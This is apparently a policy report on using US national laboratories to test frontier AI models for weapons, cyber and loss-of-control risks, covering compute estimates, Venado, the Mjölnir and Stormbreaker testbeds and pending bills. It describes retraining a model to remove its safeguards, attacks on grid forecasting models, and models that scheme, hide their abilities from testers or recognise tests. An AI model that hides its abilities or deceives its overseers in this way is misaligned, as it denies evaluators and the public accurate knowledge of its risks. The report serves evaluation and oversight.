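2,000 gigabytes ÷ 100 gigabytes per chip = 20 chips

Thirty-two chips should be enough, with some room for conversations in progress. They fit in four standard AI servers and would answer the same questions in under two hours. Anyone can download public model weights, but for a private model the company has to hand over the weights, which are among its most valuable secrets.

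Evaluators might retrain a model to remove its safeguards, so that it learns to comply instead of refusing. They might train it on 10,000 example answers of 1,000 tokens each, going through the set three times.

3 × 10,000 × 1,000 = 30 million tokens

30 million × 600 billion ÷ 300 trillion per second = 60,000 seconds ≈ 17 chip-hours

This takes less computing than the question set did, but it can take more memory. Adjusting every weight takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which requires at least 160 chips and fits more comfortably on 200. A common shortcut is to train a small set of added weights and leave the originals unchanged, which should fit on about 32 chips.

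Evaluators can skip the retraining if the developer supplies a version without safeguards, as developers often do for CAISI. They might still want to test what the model could do after further training on a subject. Training it on 10 billion tokens of technical papers would take about 5,600 chip-hours, or a little over a day on 200 chips. If the papers contained Restricted Data, the training would have to run on an approved classified system, and the new weights would probably be classified too.

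**Running long agent tasks many times.** An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Evaluators might set 100 tasks, try five combinations of instructions and tools, and allow 50 attempts at each, with 2 million tokens per attempt.

100 × 5 × 50 × 2 million = 50 billion tokens

50 billion ÷ 500 per second = 100 million seconds ≈ 28,000 chip-hours

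Evaluators need to repeat tasks because agents can succeed rarely and unpredictably. If an agent fails a task 50 times in a row, evaluators can rule out a success rate above about 6 percent with 95 percent confidence. An agent that succeeds 2 percent of the time would need about 150 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The total rises much further if the agent can run scientific simulations. With 20 simulations per attempt, each taking one chip-hour, the 25,000 attempts would need another 500,000 chip-hours.

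| Job | Chip-hours | Chips | What evaluators need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set on the developer's servers | 56 | None of their own | An office and a connection |
| Question set on a government machine | 56 | About 32 | A few servers, in an approved building if the questions are classified |
| Retraining to remove safeguards | 17 | 32 to 200 | The same servers or a small cluster |
| Long agent tasks | 28,000 | 32 for 36 days, or 1,000 for 28 hours | A large cluster or cloud |
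| Long agent tasks with simulations | 530,000 | 2,500 for nearly 9 days | A supercomputer |

Only the last job clearly calls for a laboratory supercomputer. Even for that job, the weapons laboratories' simulation codes may matter more than their hardware, since companies can rent thousands of chips but have no access to classified warhead codes. For the other agent tasks, a large machine mainly saves time, which could be important before a model's release, when evaluators may have days rather than weeks.

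### OpenAI's models on Venado

The best-documented case of a laboratory hosting a private company's frontier model is at Los Alamos. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia built the laboratory's Venado supercomputer in 2024. It has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, which are suited to AI, and 920 general-purpose processors.

In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or another of its "o-series" reasoning models on Venado. That May, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos also moved Venado to a classified network in 2025. Vox dates the move to August, while NNSA (2025) said on August 28 only that it had happened "earlier this year".

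Staff at all three weapons laboratories can use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT, but the system is not connected to the wider internet. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming.

Because the weights are on Venado, a classified government machine, cleared weapons scientists can put secret information in their questions. By the estimates above, a copy of the model would use little more than 1 percent of Venado's AI chips, and the whole machine could finish the large set of agent tasks, without simulations, in about 11 hours.

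Vox gave Venado's speed as about 10 exaflops, or 10 quintillion calculations per second. That is nearly 4 quadrillion per AI chip, about four times the rate assumed above. The higher figure is presumably for less precise arithmetic, which is often precise enough for AI models but not for many physics simulations.

Los Alamos bought Venado for purposes other than testing AI models. Researchers used it in its first year for materials science, disease treatment and power grid resilience. After the move, NNSA planned to use it for national security research, including studies of how plutonium ages.

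NNSA's plans also included "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". This could refer to safeguards in AI models, though the announcement does not explain the phrase. Neither the announcement nor the Vox article describes a test of whether o3 could help someone build a weapon. The laboratories may have run such tests in secret, since the subject and the machine are both classified.

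A later document suggests that Los Alamos wants to do more evaluation than it can now afford. *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), an August fact sheet from Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists Venado among the laboratory's existing strengths and says it advances work on materials, medicine, simulation and energy security. A separate list of things that a national initiative and sustained investment would make possible includes "Evaluate AI's reliability, safety, and security." The fact sheet makes a case for funding, so it is not a full record of what Venado does, but an established testing program would have been a natural thing to advertise there.

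The installation was also slow compared with the pace of model releases. About four months passed between OpenAI's announcement and the delivery of the weights, and it took up to three more months to get the model running on the classified network. Contracts, security reviews and adapting the software to Venado probably caused more of the delay than carrying the files, which cannot have added much because a few terabytes fit on a handful of drives. Later deliveries could be much faster with a standing agreement and a system already set up for that developer's software.

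Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model on Venado as o3, and Vox still described it as o3 in April 2026. Neither laboratory staff nor OpenAI appears to have announced a replacement. By late 2026, o3 is several generations behind OpenAI's best models, so evaluators would learn little about current risks from testing it. They could still use it to develop questions and check that graders agree.

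Evaluators would have to share Venado with people who rely on it for other work. The 2024 agreement between DOE and Commerce does not reserve computer time for testing, and the move to the classified network has already cut off a number of research projects. A laboratory whose scientists depend on a company's model may also have a conflict of interest when it tests that company's products.

### New machines at Los Alamos and Argonne

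Los Alamos plans two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, partly because Venado is no longer available for open research. One is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. The laboratory chose Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia to develop them in October 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025).

Vox reported that Los Alamos planned to introduce both systems in the summer of 2026. But NNSA (2026) still described them as planned in mid-July, so that timing looks doubtful. Their stated purpose is to help scientists assess and modernize nuclear weapons without explosive tests.

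In the same month, DOE announced two even larger AI machines for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. Solstice would be the largest AI supercomputer at any of the national laboratories. Oracle, a cloud computing company, also agreed to give DOE immediate access to other AI computers.

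DOE said that construction of Equinox would begin immediately, and *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025) reported that delivery was due in the first half of 2026. This schedule seems to have slipped. An undated Argonne National Laboratory page, online in June 2026, described both machines as "in the planning stages". On November 20, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) called Lux, a different machine at Oak Ridge, the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. If Equinox is part of that program, it was not yet running then.

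Less is known about Solstice. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing on a personal website, found it unclear who was paying for the machine, where it would go or exactly what research it was for. Argonne has since said that both machines will be on its campus. DOE does not appear to have announced that Solstice is operating.

DOE intends both Argonne machines for open science. Researchers would use them to train new frontier models and to run AI agents that help with experiments. The machines are so large because of training. Training the model assumed above from scratch on 20 trillion tokens would take about 11 million chip-hours, 400 times as much as the agent tests without simulations. Even if Blackwell chips were no faster than the assumed chip, Equinox could finish those agent tests in about three hours and Solstice in 17 minutes, so Solstice would offer evaluators little that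 Equinox did not.

A supercomputer for open science is probably the wrong place for AI tests that involve nuclear secrets. It could be useful for large unclassified tests, such as chemistry or hacking tasks for agents, if DOE allocated time for them.

Argonne already has smaller equipment that might be enough for some experiments. Its computing facility has four Cerebras CS-3 systems, which can train and adjust models of up to about 200 billion parameters (weights), according to the ALCF's *New Systems*. That is a fifth of the size assumed above, but many models with public weights are no larger. Argonne keeps the systems in its AI Testbed, which exists for scientists to try out unusual AI hardware, not to test the safety of models.

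### NNSA's classified cloud

A cloud computing system built by Amazon and NNSA may suit ordinary evaluations better than a supercomputer. NNSA (2026) announced the system on June 30. It can handle Restricted Data up to the Secret level, and it was the first cloud approved to do so across all of NNSA. Staff at different laboratories, weapons plants and other sites can use it to share data and software.

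If NNSA put a new model on this cloud, a plutonium specialist at Los Alamos and an explosives specialist at Livermore could question the same copy and mark each other's samples without traveling. NNSA would not have to install the model separately at each laboratory. By the estimates above, 32 suitable chips would be enough for a small team, though NNSA has not said how many AI chips the cloud has.

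The new cloud's Secret limit could be a problem because evaluators would be unable to move any Top Secret material to it from NNSA's 2024 tests of Claude, which took place in a top secret environment. They would have to keep the most sensitive questions on another system.

NNSA said the cloud is for engineering and product development, simulation, data analysis, and its first projects under the Genesis Mission. It did not mention testing commercial AI models, and there is no public sign that it has put Claude or any other frontier model on the cloud for evaluation.

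### Mjölnir

Lawrence Livermore has built two systems specifically for testing AI, both with DOE's office for cybersecurity and energy emergencies. They concern power grid safety rather than weapons.

The first testbed, Mjölnir, opened in April 2026. It is for evaluating AI models that help operate, plan or manage energy systems. Electric utilities, grid operators, technology suppliers and researchers can use it, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

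A user uploads a model and runs simulated attacks on it. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) gives two aims an attacker might have, manipulating the model's behavior and extracting private information, but does not name specific attacks. For example, someone might slightly alter the weather data that a model uses to forecast electricity demand, so that the utility prepares too little power. Someone else might query a model repeatedly to find out how much electricity a particular factory uses.

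Mjölnir then measures how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely and to reveal sensitive data. It also shows how the model performs when other parts of the system fail or an attacker takes them over. A utility choosing between two forecasting models could run the same attacks on both and see which holds up better and by how much.

Mjölnir's users want to know what an attacker could do to a model, while weapons evaluators want to know what an attacker could do with one. Because Mjölnir requires users to upload the model, it is also better suited to models that a utility or supplier owns. A utility that rents access to a private frontier model does not have the weights to upload.

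### Stormbreaker

Stormbreaker, announced in July 2026, is much closer to a frontier model evaluation. It extends Mjölnir to language models and agents working with power systems and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers.

The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of giving different models the same fixed set of challenges. This allows a fair comparison but varies only the model, while results in real use also depend on the system's general instructions, the user's prompts, guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the model's environment.

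Users of Stormbreaker can vary these in a controlled way, which DOE calls configuration transfer. Suppose an agent has to find out why a substation keeps disconnecting. Evaluators could run the task with and without a network scanner, keeping everything else the same, to measure how much the scanner helps. They could then move the agent to a different substation and see whether it still succeeds.

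Thorough testing of this kind quickly comes to require many runs. With three options for each of the six factors, including the model, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, or 14,580 runs at 20 runs each. Changing one factor at a time from a standard setup requires only 13 combinations and 260 runs, but it would miss cases where two changes matter only together, such as a new tool that is useless without instructions.

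The other method, limit discovery, makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. Unlike a fixed question set, it does not become too easy as models improve, but evaluators still need to run each difficulty level more than once. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time at one level would fail its first attempt there one time in five, and stopping at that failure would underestimate it. Evaluators would also need to try better prompts and tools at the point of failure.

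DOE says that operators can use Stormbreaker to study defensive tasks and how an attacker could use AI. It has not published the tasks, the models tested so far or any scores, and it does not explain in its announcement whether users upload a model or connect to one on a developer's servers. It is therefore too early to judge how well Stormbreaker works. Still, the design is good evidence that people at Livermore understand elicitation, because they made prompts, tools and repeated trials central to the test.

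Livermore could apply the same two methods to biological, chemical or nuclear tasks. It would need new scenarios and expert graders, plus a classified copy of the system for tasks involving nuclear secrets. DOE has not announced such a version. For now, Stormbreaker contributes most directly to cyber testing. Commerce leads the unclassified work in that area and could use realistic power-grid tasks that few other organizations can build.

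## What programs have been built or proposed at the laboratories?

DOE set up Mjölnir and Stormbreaker under powers it already had, and no company has to use either program. Congress does not appear to have passed a law requiring AI developers to give their models to the laboratories. Members have proposed several such laws since 2023, including one that would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for refusing. Meanwhile, most of the new money has gone toward using AI at the laboratories, mainly through the Genesis Mission.

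### Plans from 2023 and 2024

Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico introduced the *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act*, or TEST AI Act, in October 2023. The bill aimed to improve NIST's AI testbeds and get agencies to coordinate in building them, which would have helped NIST draw on DOE's laboratories. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a rewritten version, but Congress never passed it and it lapsed in January 2025. By then, DOE and Commerce had signed their 2024 memorandum, which did some of what the bill proposed.

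In July 2024 DOE announced a much bigger plan, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), under which the laboratories would prepare their scientific data for AI, build larger computers, train their own models and work on making AI safe. DOE needed Congress to pay for this. The Department of Energy AI Act, a Senate bill from Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years and given DOE 180 days to set up FASST. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law.

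The bill covered testing. Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* (2024) listed radiological, nuclear, biological and chemical threats among the dangers the bill addressed. But testing was one part of a large research program, so the $2.4 billion was not for testing alone. A House bill with nearly the same name, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, followed in September. Neither bill became law, and FASST never received the money DOE wanted for it.

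### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission has taken over much of FASST's scientific purpose. In an executive order of November 24, 2025, President Trump told DOE to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models into one research platform. DOE had until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem.

The order provided no money. In July 2026 the White House announced plans to invest $5 billion in the mission across several agencies, including DOE and NNSA, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). DOE had selected 278 projects involving 342 institutions.

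There is little sign that any of this pays for testing whether companies' models are dangerous. A week after the order, NNSA asked AI innovators what they could offer, but it wanted to bring AI into its own operations, according to an earlier ExchangeMonitor *Morning Briefing* (2025). A Senate bill described in *Senate Bill Seeks to Increase DOE's AI Adoption to Advance Scientific Discovery* (2026) is likewise about using AI for research at the 17 laboratories. Genesis probably pays for some reliability testing, because scientists who rely on a model have to check how often it is wrong. Some of the 278 projects may also concern safety. Neither is a program to test whether a new commercial model could help someone build a weapon.

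The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* restricts what NNSA can spend on AI research, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Other parts of DOE may still set up a national security AI research program, and outside organizations running such a program may use NNSA's resources if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with nuclear work. NNSA can probably continue testing AI models for nuclear risks, since that work is part of its nuclear security mission. It would have more trouble funding a broad program on hacking or deception from its own budget.

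### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill, S. 2938, would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within DOE and require developers to take part. It would give DOE more access to companies' models than any other proposal.

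The bill covers any AI system whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so a model that uses 300 billion weights for each token would pass this threshold after about 56 trillion tokens. At 300 trillion calculations per second per chip, that training would take about 93 million chip-hours, or 39 days on 100,000 chips. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as companies that have probably trained models on this scale.

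A fixed threshold is simple to apply, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. A small model trained only on biology could be dangerous and still fall far below the threshold. The secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass another law to approve it.

A developer would have to give DOE, on request, the materials needed for the program, which could include the system's code, training data, weights, and details of how the company designed and trained it. NNSA and CAISI can currently get these materials only if a company agrees to provide them.

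The duty would also apply to anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered system, and to any company preparing to start a training run, so DOE could ask about a model before it existed. A company that kept a model for its own staff would still have to participate, even though the bill counts a system as deployed only once someone outside the company can use it.

Under the bill, a developer that did not comply could not legally deploy its system, whether by selling access or by publishing the weights. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no maximum.

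However, the ban depends on whether a company cooperates, not on its test results. A company that handed over everything could still release its model after an alarming report, or before DOE had finished testing. Hawley and Blumenthal designed the program to collect evidence for Congress, which would decide later whether to regulate.

The DOE program would offer "standardized and classified testing" to estimate how likely an AI system is to be involved in incidents such as use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and scheming. The bill defines scheming as deceiving the people who design or operate the system. A model that hid its true abilities from testers would meet this definition.

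Some of the definitions are too loose to test against. Loss of control includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. The list of incidents also includes significant harm to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets, which no laboratory can measure by prompting a model.

The Commerce Department is now responsible for some of this work, such as testing for loss of control. The bill mentions neither CAISI nor the national laboratories, so the secretary of energy would decide whether to involve either.

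DOE would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan would cover subjects such as licensing, the monitoring of AI hardware and the possible need for a new agency. DOE would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape human control. The bill names nationalization as one option. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

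### What DOE would have to do in 90 days

The secretary would have 90 days from enactment to establish the program, and appointing a director and opening an office might technically be enough to meet that deadline. But the bill does not set a later start date for the developers' duties, so companies would have to participate in a program that did not yet exist. Unless DOE very quickly announced what counted as compliance, companies would not know whether they could lawfully release a model in the meantime.

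DOE would then have to find out which developers the law covered. Developers rarely publish how much computing they used for training, so DOE would need them to declare it. Officials could roughly check a declaration by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run.

The bill authorizes no money. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, computing for a large set of agent tasks needing 28,000 chip-hours would cost about $84,000 per model, or about $2.5 million a year for 30 models. Staff, security clearances and secure rooms would cost much more than computing. DOE would have to take the money from existing programs until Congress provided some, and the new restriction on NNSA's AI spending could make this harder.

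The deadline looks least realistic for classified testing. Los Alamos and OpenAI took up to seven months to get from announcing their plan to running o3 on Venado's classified network, and OpenAI wanted the project to succeed. DOE would have less than half that time to make arrangements for at least five developers, including any that objected. NNSA's new classified cloud might save some of this work if it has enough suitable chips.

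The files would be easy to move, since even the training data, by far the largest part, would fit on a dozen large drives (56 trillion tokens of text is about 224 terabytes). Deciding who may open them would be harder, because the bill has no specific protections for trade secrets, and training data can contain personal information and copyrighted books. DOE could postpone many of these problems by asking only for weights at first, since developers have to provide materials only on request.

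DOE would also need tests. NNSA already has nuclear ones, and Livermore could adapt Stormbreaker's power-grid tasks, but much less exists for testing scheming and loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different federal proposal, warned that the necessary evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors did not yet exist, and expected them to take several years to develop. The bill also calls for red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and any such people at the laboratories already have other jobs.

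Biden's 2024 memorandum limits each evaluation to 30 days. If every evaluation took that long and five developers each finished six covered models a year, DOE would have to test an average of about 2.5 models at once.

5 × 6 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5 models under test on an average day

The number would be higher whenever several companies released models in the same month, and much higher if DOE had to test every internal version.

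On day 90, the program could plausibly have a declaration form, a secure way to receive weights, NNSA's existing nuclear tests and a few red teams testing models on the developers' servers. That would still improve on voluntary access. DOE would probably need at least another year to develop reliable classified tests for the other dangers, so it would struggle to have much evidence ready for the day-360 plan.

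### Why the bill has not moved

The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee, and the bill does not appear to have had a vote since. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after groups of AI agents hacked into public websites. They wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against stifling innovation and signaled that the House would not act before the election. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

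Unfinished bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the senators would have to reintroduce theirs. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect Democrats to control the next Congress. Maria Cantwell, now the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, would then be in line to lead the committee. In October she published a framework for regulating AI that includes a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her leadership could improve a testing bill's prospects, though the bill might not give the work to DOE, and Trump could veto it.

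### The ATOMIC Act

A narrower bill, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would direct NNSA to set up a program for evaluating advanced AI systems for nuclear risk. This would give the laboratories a job much closer to what they already do. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced the bill on July 27 with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat.

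Under the proposed ATOMIC Act, the laboratories would test whether a model reveals sensitive nuclear information, evades its safeguards, deceives people or acts unpredictably when the stakes are high, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Rep. Jacobs's office. KSL reports that the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes generating Restricted Data. Checking for Restricted Data requires staff with security clearances, so this part of the testing would be hard to do outside the laboratories.

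Accounts of the threshold differ. Jacobs's office wrote that the bill applies only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. KSL reported that a company could also qualify by the amount of computing it used, which it gave as 10²⁶ operations per second. That is ten million times Venado's speed, so "per second" is almost certainly a mistake, and the figure is probably a total number of operations, as in S. 2938.

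A $2 billion spending threshold could miss a developer that builds a capable model for far less by copying other companies' models. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told KSL that the Chinese company DeepSeek had asked American models millions of questions and learned from the answers.

Developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets. The program would last seven years, and DOE would report to Congress within a year and then annually. The bill would restore in law something like the yearly nuclear assessment that Trump ended when he rescinded Biden's memorandum, but Congress would receive it instead of the president.

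KSL described the tests as taking place before a model's public release, but the sponsors' summary does not mention a power to stop a release. Caprio said that the program was "not putting guardrails on it" and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. The bill went to the House Science Committee and does not appear to have advanced. It would also lapse in January.

### Hazard levels modeled on nuclear facilities

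The laboratories could also help decide what counts as a dangerous model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, proposes that the laboratories work with NIST and the defense, intelligence and health agencies to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

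The proposal borrows from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for work with pathogens and from DOE's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. DOE has three main categories, based on whether an accident could do significant harm beyond the site, across the site or only close by. A facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, compared with published limits.

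Nuclear safeguards are a useful precedent because everyone knows in advance which ones a facility will need. But inspectors can measure radioactive material, and AI has no equivalent quantity. The nearest is training computation, which is a poor guide to whether a model can help with a particular weapon. Officials would have to base a model's level on evaluations, and could set it too low if the tests failed to bring out the model's full abilities. Unlike a store of plutonium, a model might also become more dangerous after release as people gave it better tools and prompts, so its level might have to rise.

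Federal examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards, with full access to facilities and models. Regulators already oversee banks and nuclear power plants in a similar way. The paper does not assign the examiners to a department, so the laboratories' clearest role would be writing the rules, and they might do little of the testing. The paper also proposes independent testing of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, and penalties for companies that knowingly hide serious risks.

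### Bills that choose Commerce

Most of the recent activity in Congress favors the Department of Commerce over the Department of Energy. Hashim and colleagues compare three major bills that would each create a regulator in Commerce and let the government block dangerous models.

Jacobs and Maloy also outlined one of these, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, in November with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The secretary of commerce could stop a release, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but object that most of its measures would take effect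 only after 18 months. The sponsors of S. 2938 thought a testing program could be built much faster and would have given DOE 90 days.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organizations to test models.

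Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a similar structure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting. Evaluators would register with Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Nuclear weapons are not on that list, although Anthropic has the best-known nuclear testing partnership of any developer.

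Other bills deal with parts of the problem:

- Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill would enable testing before public release and create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. It defines a frontier model by whether it performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks. Unlike a computing threshold, this could cover a small specialized model, but someone would have to test the model to know whether the law applied.
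- Two House bills would give CAISI a basis in law at NIST. The House Science Committee's June 2026 text for one of them also allows for a "transfer study", apparently on whether the center should later move.
- Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

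None of these appears to have become law by early December.

### Which department should do the testing?

When introducing the ATOMIC Act, Maloy argued that DOE should do the testing because the national laboratories already have the world's leading nuclear security experts. DOE also has classified computers, guarded buildings and decades of practice in keeping weapons designs secret. A company forced to hand over its model weights would have good reason to want them stored there. Hawley and Blumenthal go further than Maloy and would have DOE test for every major danger.

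The main argument for Commerce is that it already does most of this work through CAISI, which has the access agreements and the testing record. Most AI dangers do not involve Restricted Data, and outside researchers can check unclassified tests more easily than classified ones. The proposals from Beyer, Schiff, Trahan and Anthropic all give Commerce the central role.

CAISI's weakness is a lack of money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that CAISI lacks the resources and powers to evaluate the most advanced threats independently. It puts CAISI's budget at about a tenth of its British counterpart's and calls its funding precarious. More money could fix this wherever CAISI is housed, so the shortfall supports a larger budget more than it supports moving the work to DOE.

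ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes turning the former AI Safety Institute into an independent agency with powers to regulate, rather than putting DOE or Commerce in charge. American nuclear history offers some support for this. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because the two jobs conflicted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, while DOE eventually inherited the research and the weapons. DOE now promotes AI through the Genesis Mission, and Commerce exists partly to promote American business, so either could face a similar conflict. But a new agency would take time to build, and it would still need DOE to test AI models for nuclear risks.

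The choice is less stark if one agency can hold the legal power while another runs some of the tests. Jacobs and Maloy seem to favor this split, since they support nuclear testing at DOE and a general regulator in Commerce. It looks like the best arrangement, because the law on Restricted Data requires nuclear testing to stay at DOE. For testing scheming or loss of control, DOE's main advantages are its computers and secure buildings, which another agency could use without putting DOE in charge of the program.

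A regulator in Commerce would need a stronger right to use the laboratories than the 2024 memorandum provides, especially since outside users of NNSA's resources are expected to pay the full cost under the new defense law. A bill that put the regulator in Commerce would work better if it also gave the regulator a budget for laboratory work and required DOE to provide that work.

| Program or proposal | Who tests | Power over developers | Money | Deadlines | Status, early December 2026 |
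|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST AI Act (2023) | NIST, with help from DOE | None | None announced | None announced | Lapsed January 2025 |
| FASST and Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | DOE | None | $2.4 billion a year for five years | FASST within 180 days | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Genesis Mission (2025) | No known testing of commercial models for danger | None | $5 billion planned across agencies | First demonstration within 270 days | Under way |
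| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | DOE | Must hand over code, data and weights on request; no deployment without compliance; fines of at least $1 million a day | None authorized | Start within 90 days; plan within 360 days; ends after seven years | No vote; lapses in January |
| ATOMIC Act (2026) | DOE laboratories, through NNSA | Must provide access and information | None announced | First report within one year; ends after seven years | No vote; lapses in January |
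| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) | Federal examiners; laboratories help set hazard levels | Full access for examiners; penalties for hiding risks | None announced | Hazard levels within six months | Policy paper |
| SAFE AI Act (2026) | Government evaluators under Commerce | Safety standards; Commerce can block release | None announced | Most measures after 18 months | Discussion draft |
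| MONITOR Act (2026) | Independent organizations | License needed before release | None announced | None announced | Introduced December 3 |
| FRONTIER Act (2026, revised) | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models | None announced | None announced | Not passed |

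## Can laboratory scientists replace evaluators trained at AI companies?

Laboratory scientists can probably replace developer-trained evaluators in some parts of a weapons-risk evaluation, but not yet in all. They are strongest at choosing realistic threats and grading technical answers. Developer-trained evaluators are better at eliciting a model's full capabilities and noticing when it recognizes a test, because both take long practice with frontier models.

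Laboratory scientists include weapons scientists, who know how weapons programs succeed and fail but may rarely use AI, and machine-learning researchers, who build and test models but may know nothing about weapons. The table shows who seems best placed to do each job in an evaluation.

| Job | Best placed | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | Weapons scientist | Indirect |
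| Writing tasks | Weapons scientist, with a machine-learning researcher revising | Fair, from other sciences |
| Elicitation | Developer-trained evaluator | Large effects, but no direct comparison of testers |
| Building agent tools | Laboratory machine-learning researcher or developer-trained evaluator | Fair |
| Noticing test awareness | Developer-trained evaluator | Fair; the laboratories have published little |
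| Grading | Weapons scientist | Strong for nuclear weapons, weaker elsewhere |
| Statistics | Laboratory machine-learning researcher | Mixed |
| Judging uplift | A mixed team | Fair, from biology |

### Threats, tasks and grades

Weapons scientists know which steps delayed real weapons programs, so they should usually choose the threat to test, a choice that shapes the rest of the evaluation. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos uplift trial, point out that a test of what a lone amateur could do should not require expensive software or powerful computers. A scientist used to a well-equipped laboratory could overlook this. Weapons scientists may also underestimate how much a current AI agent can help a beginner, so someone who works with frontier models should check their assumptions.

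Writing test tasks is harder to leave to subject experts alone. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports that early prompts designed with neuroscientists often specified the algorithm the scientist would have used, so an agent only had to carry out a method, not find one. When several people reviewed the tasks, they also found bugs in the scientists' reference solutions that had survived peer review. A secret test about weapons would have fewer reviewers, so its mistakes could go unnoticed for longer.

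Some tasks require expertise in both biology and software. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three such tasks, including writing code for a robot that handles liquids. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three.

That result also complicates grading, since an average expert may not recognize an answer better than their own. Physical experiments can help. Liu and colleagues ran scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a laboratory robot in three experiments, and the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences. The national laboratories have the benches and instruments to run such checks for harmless tasks.

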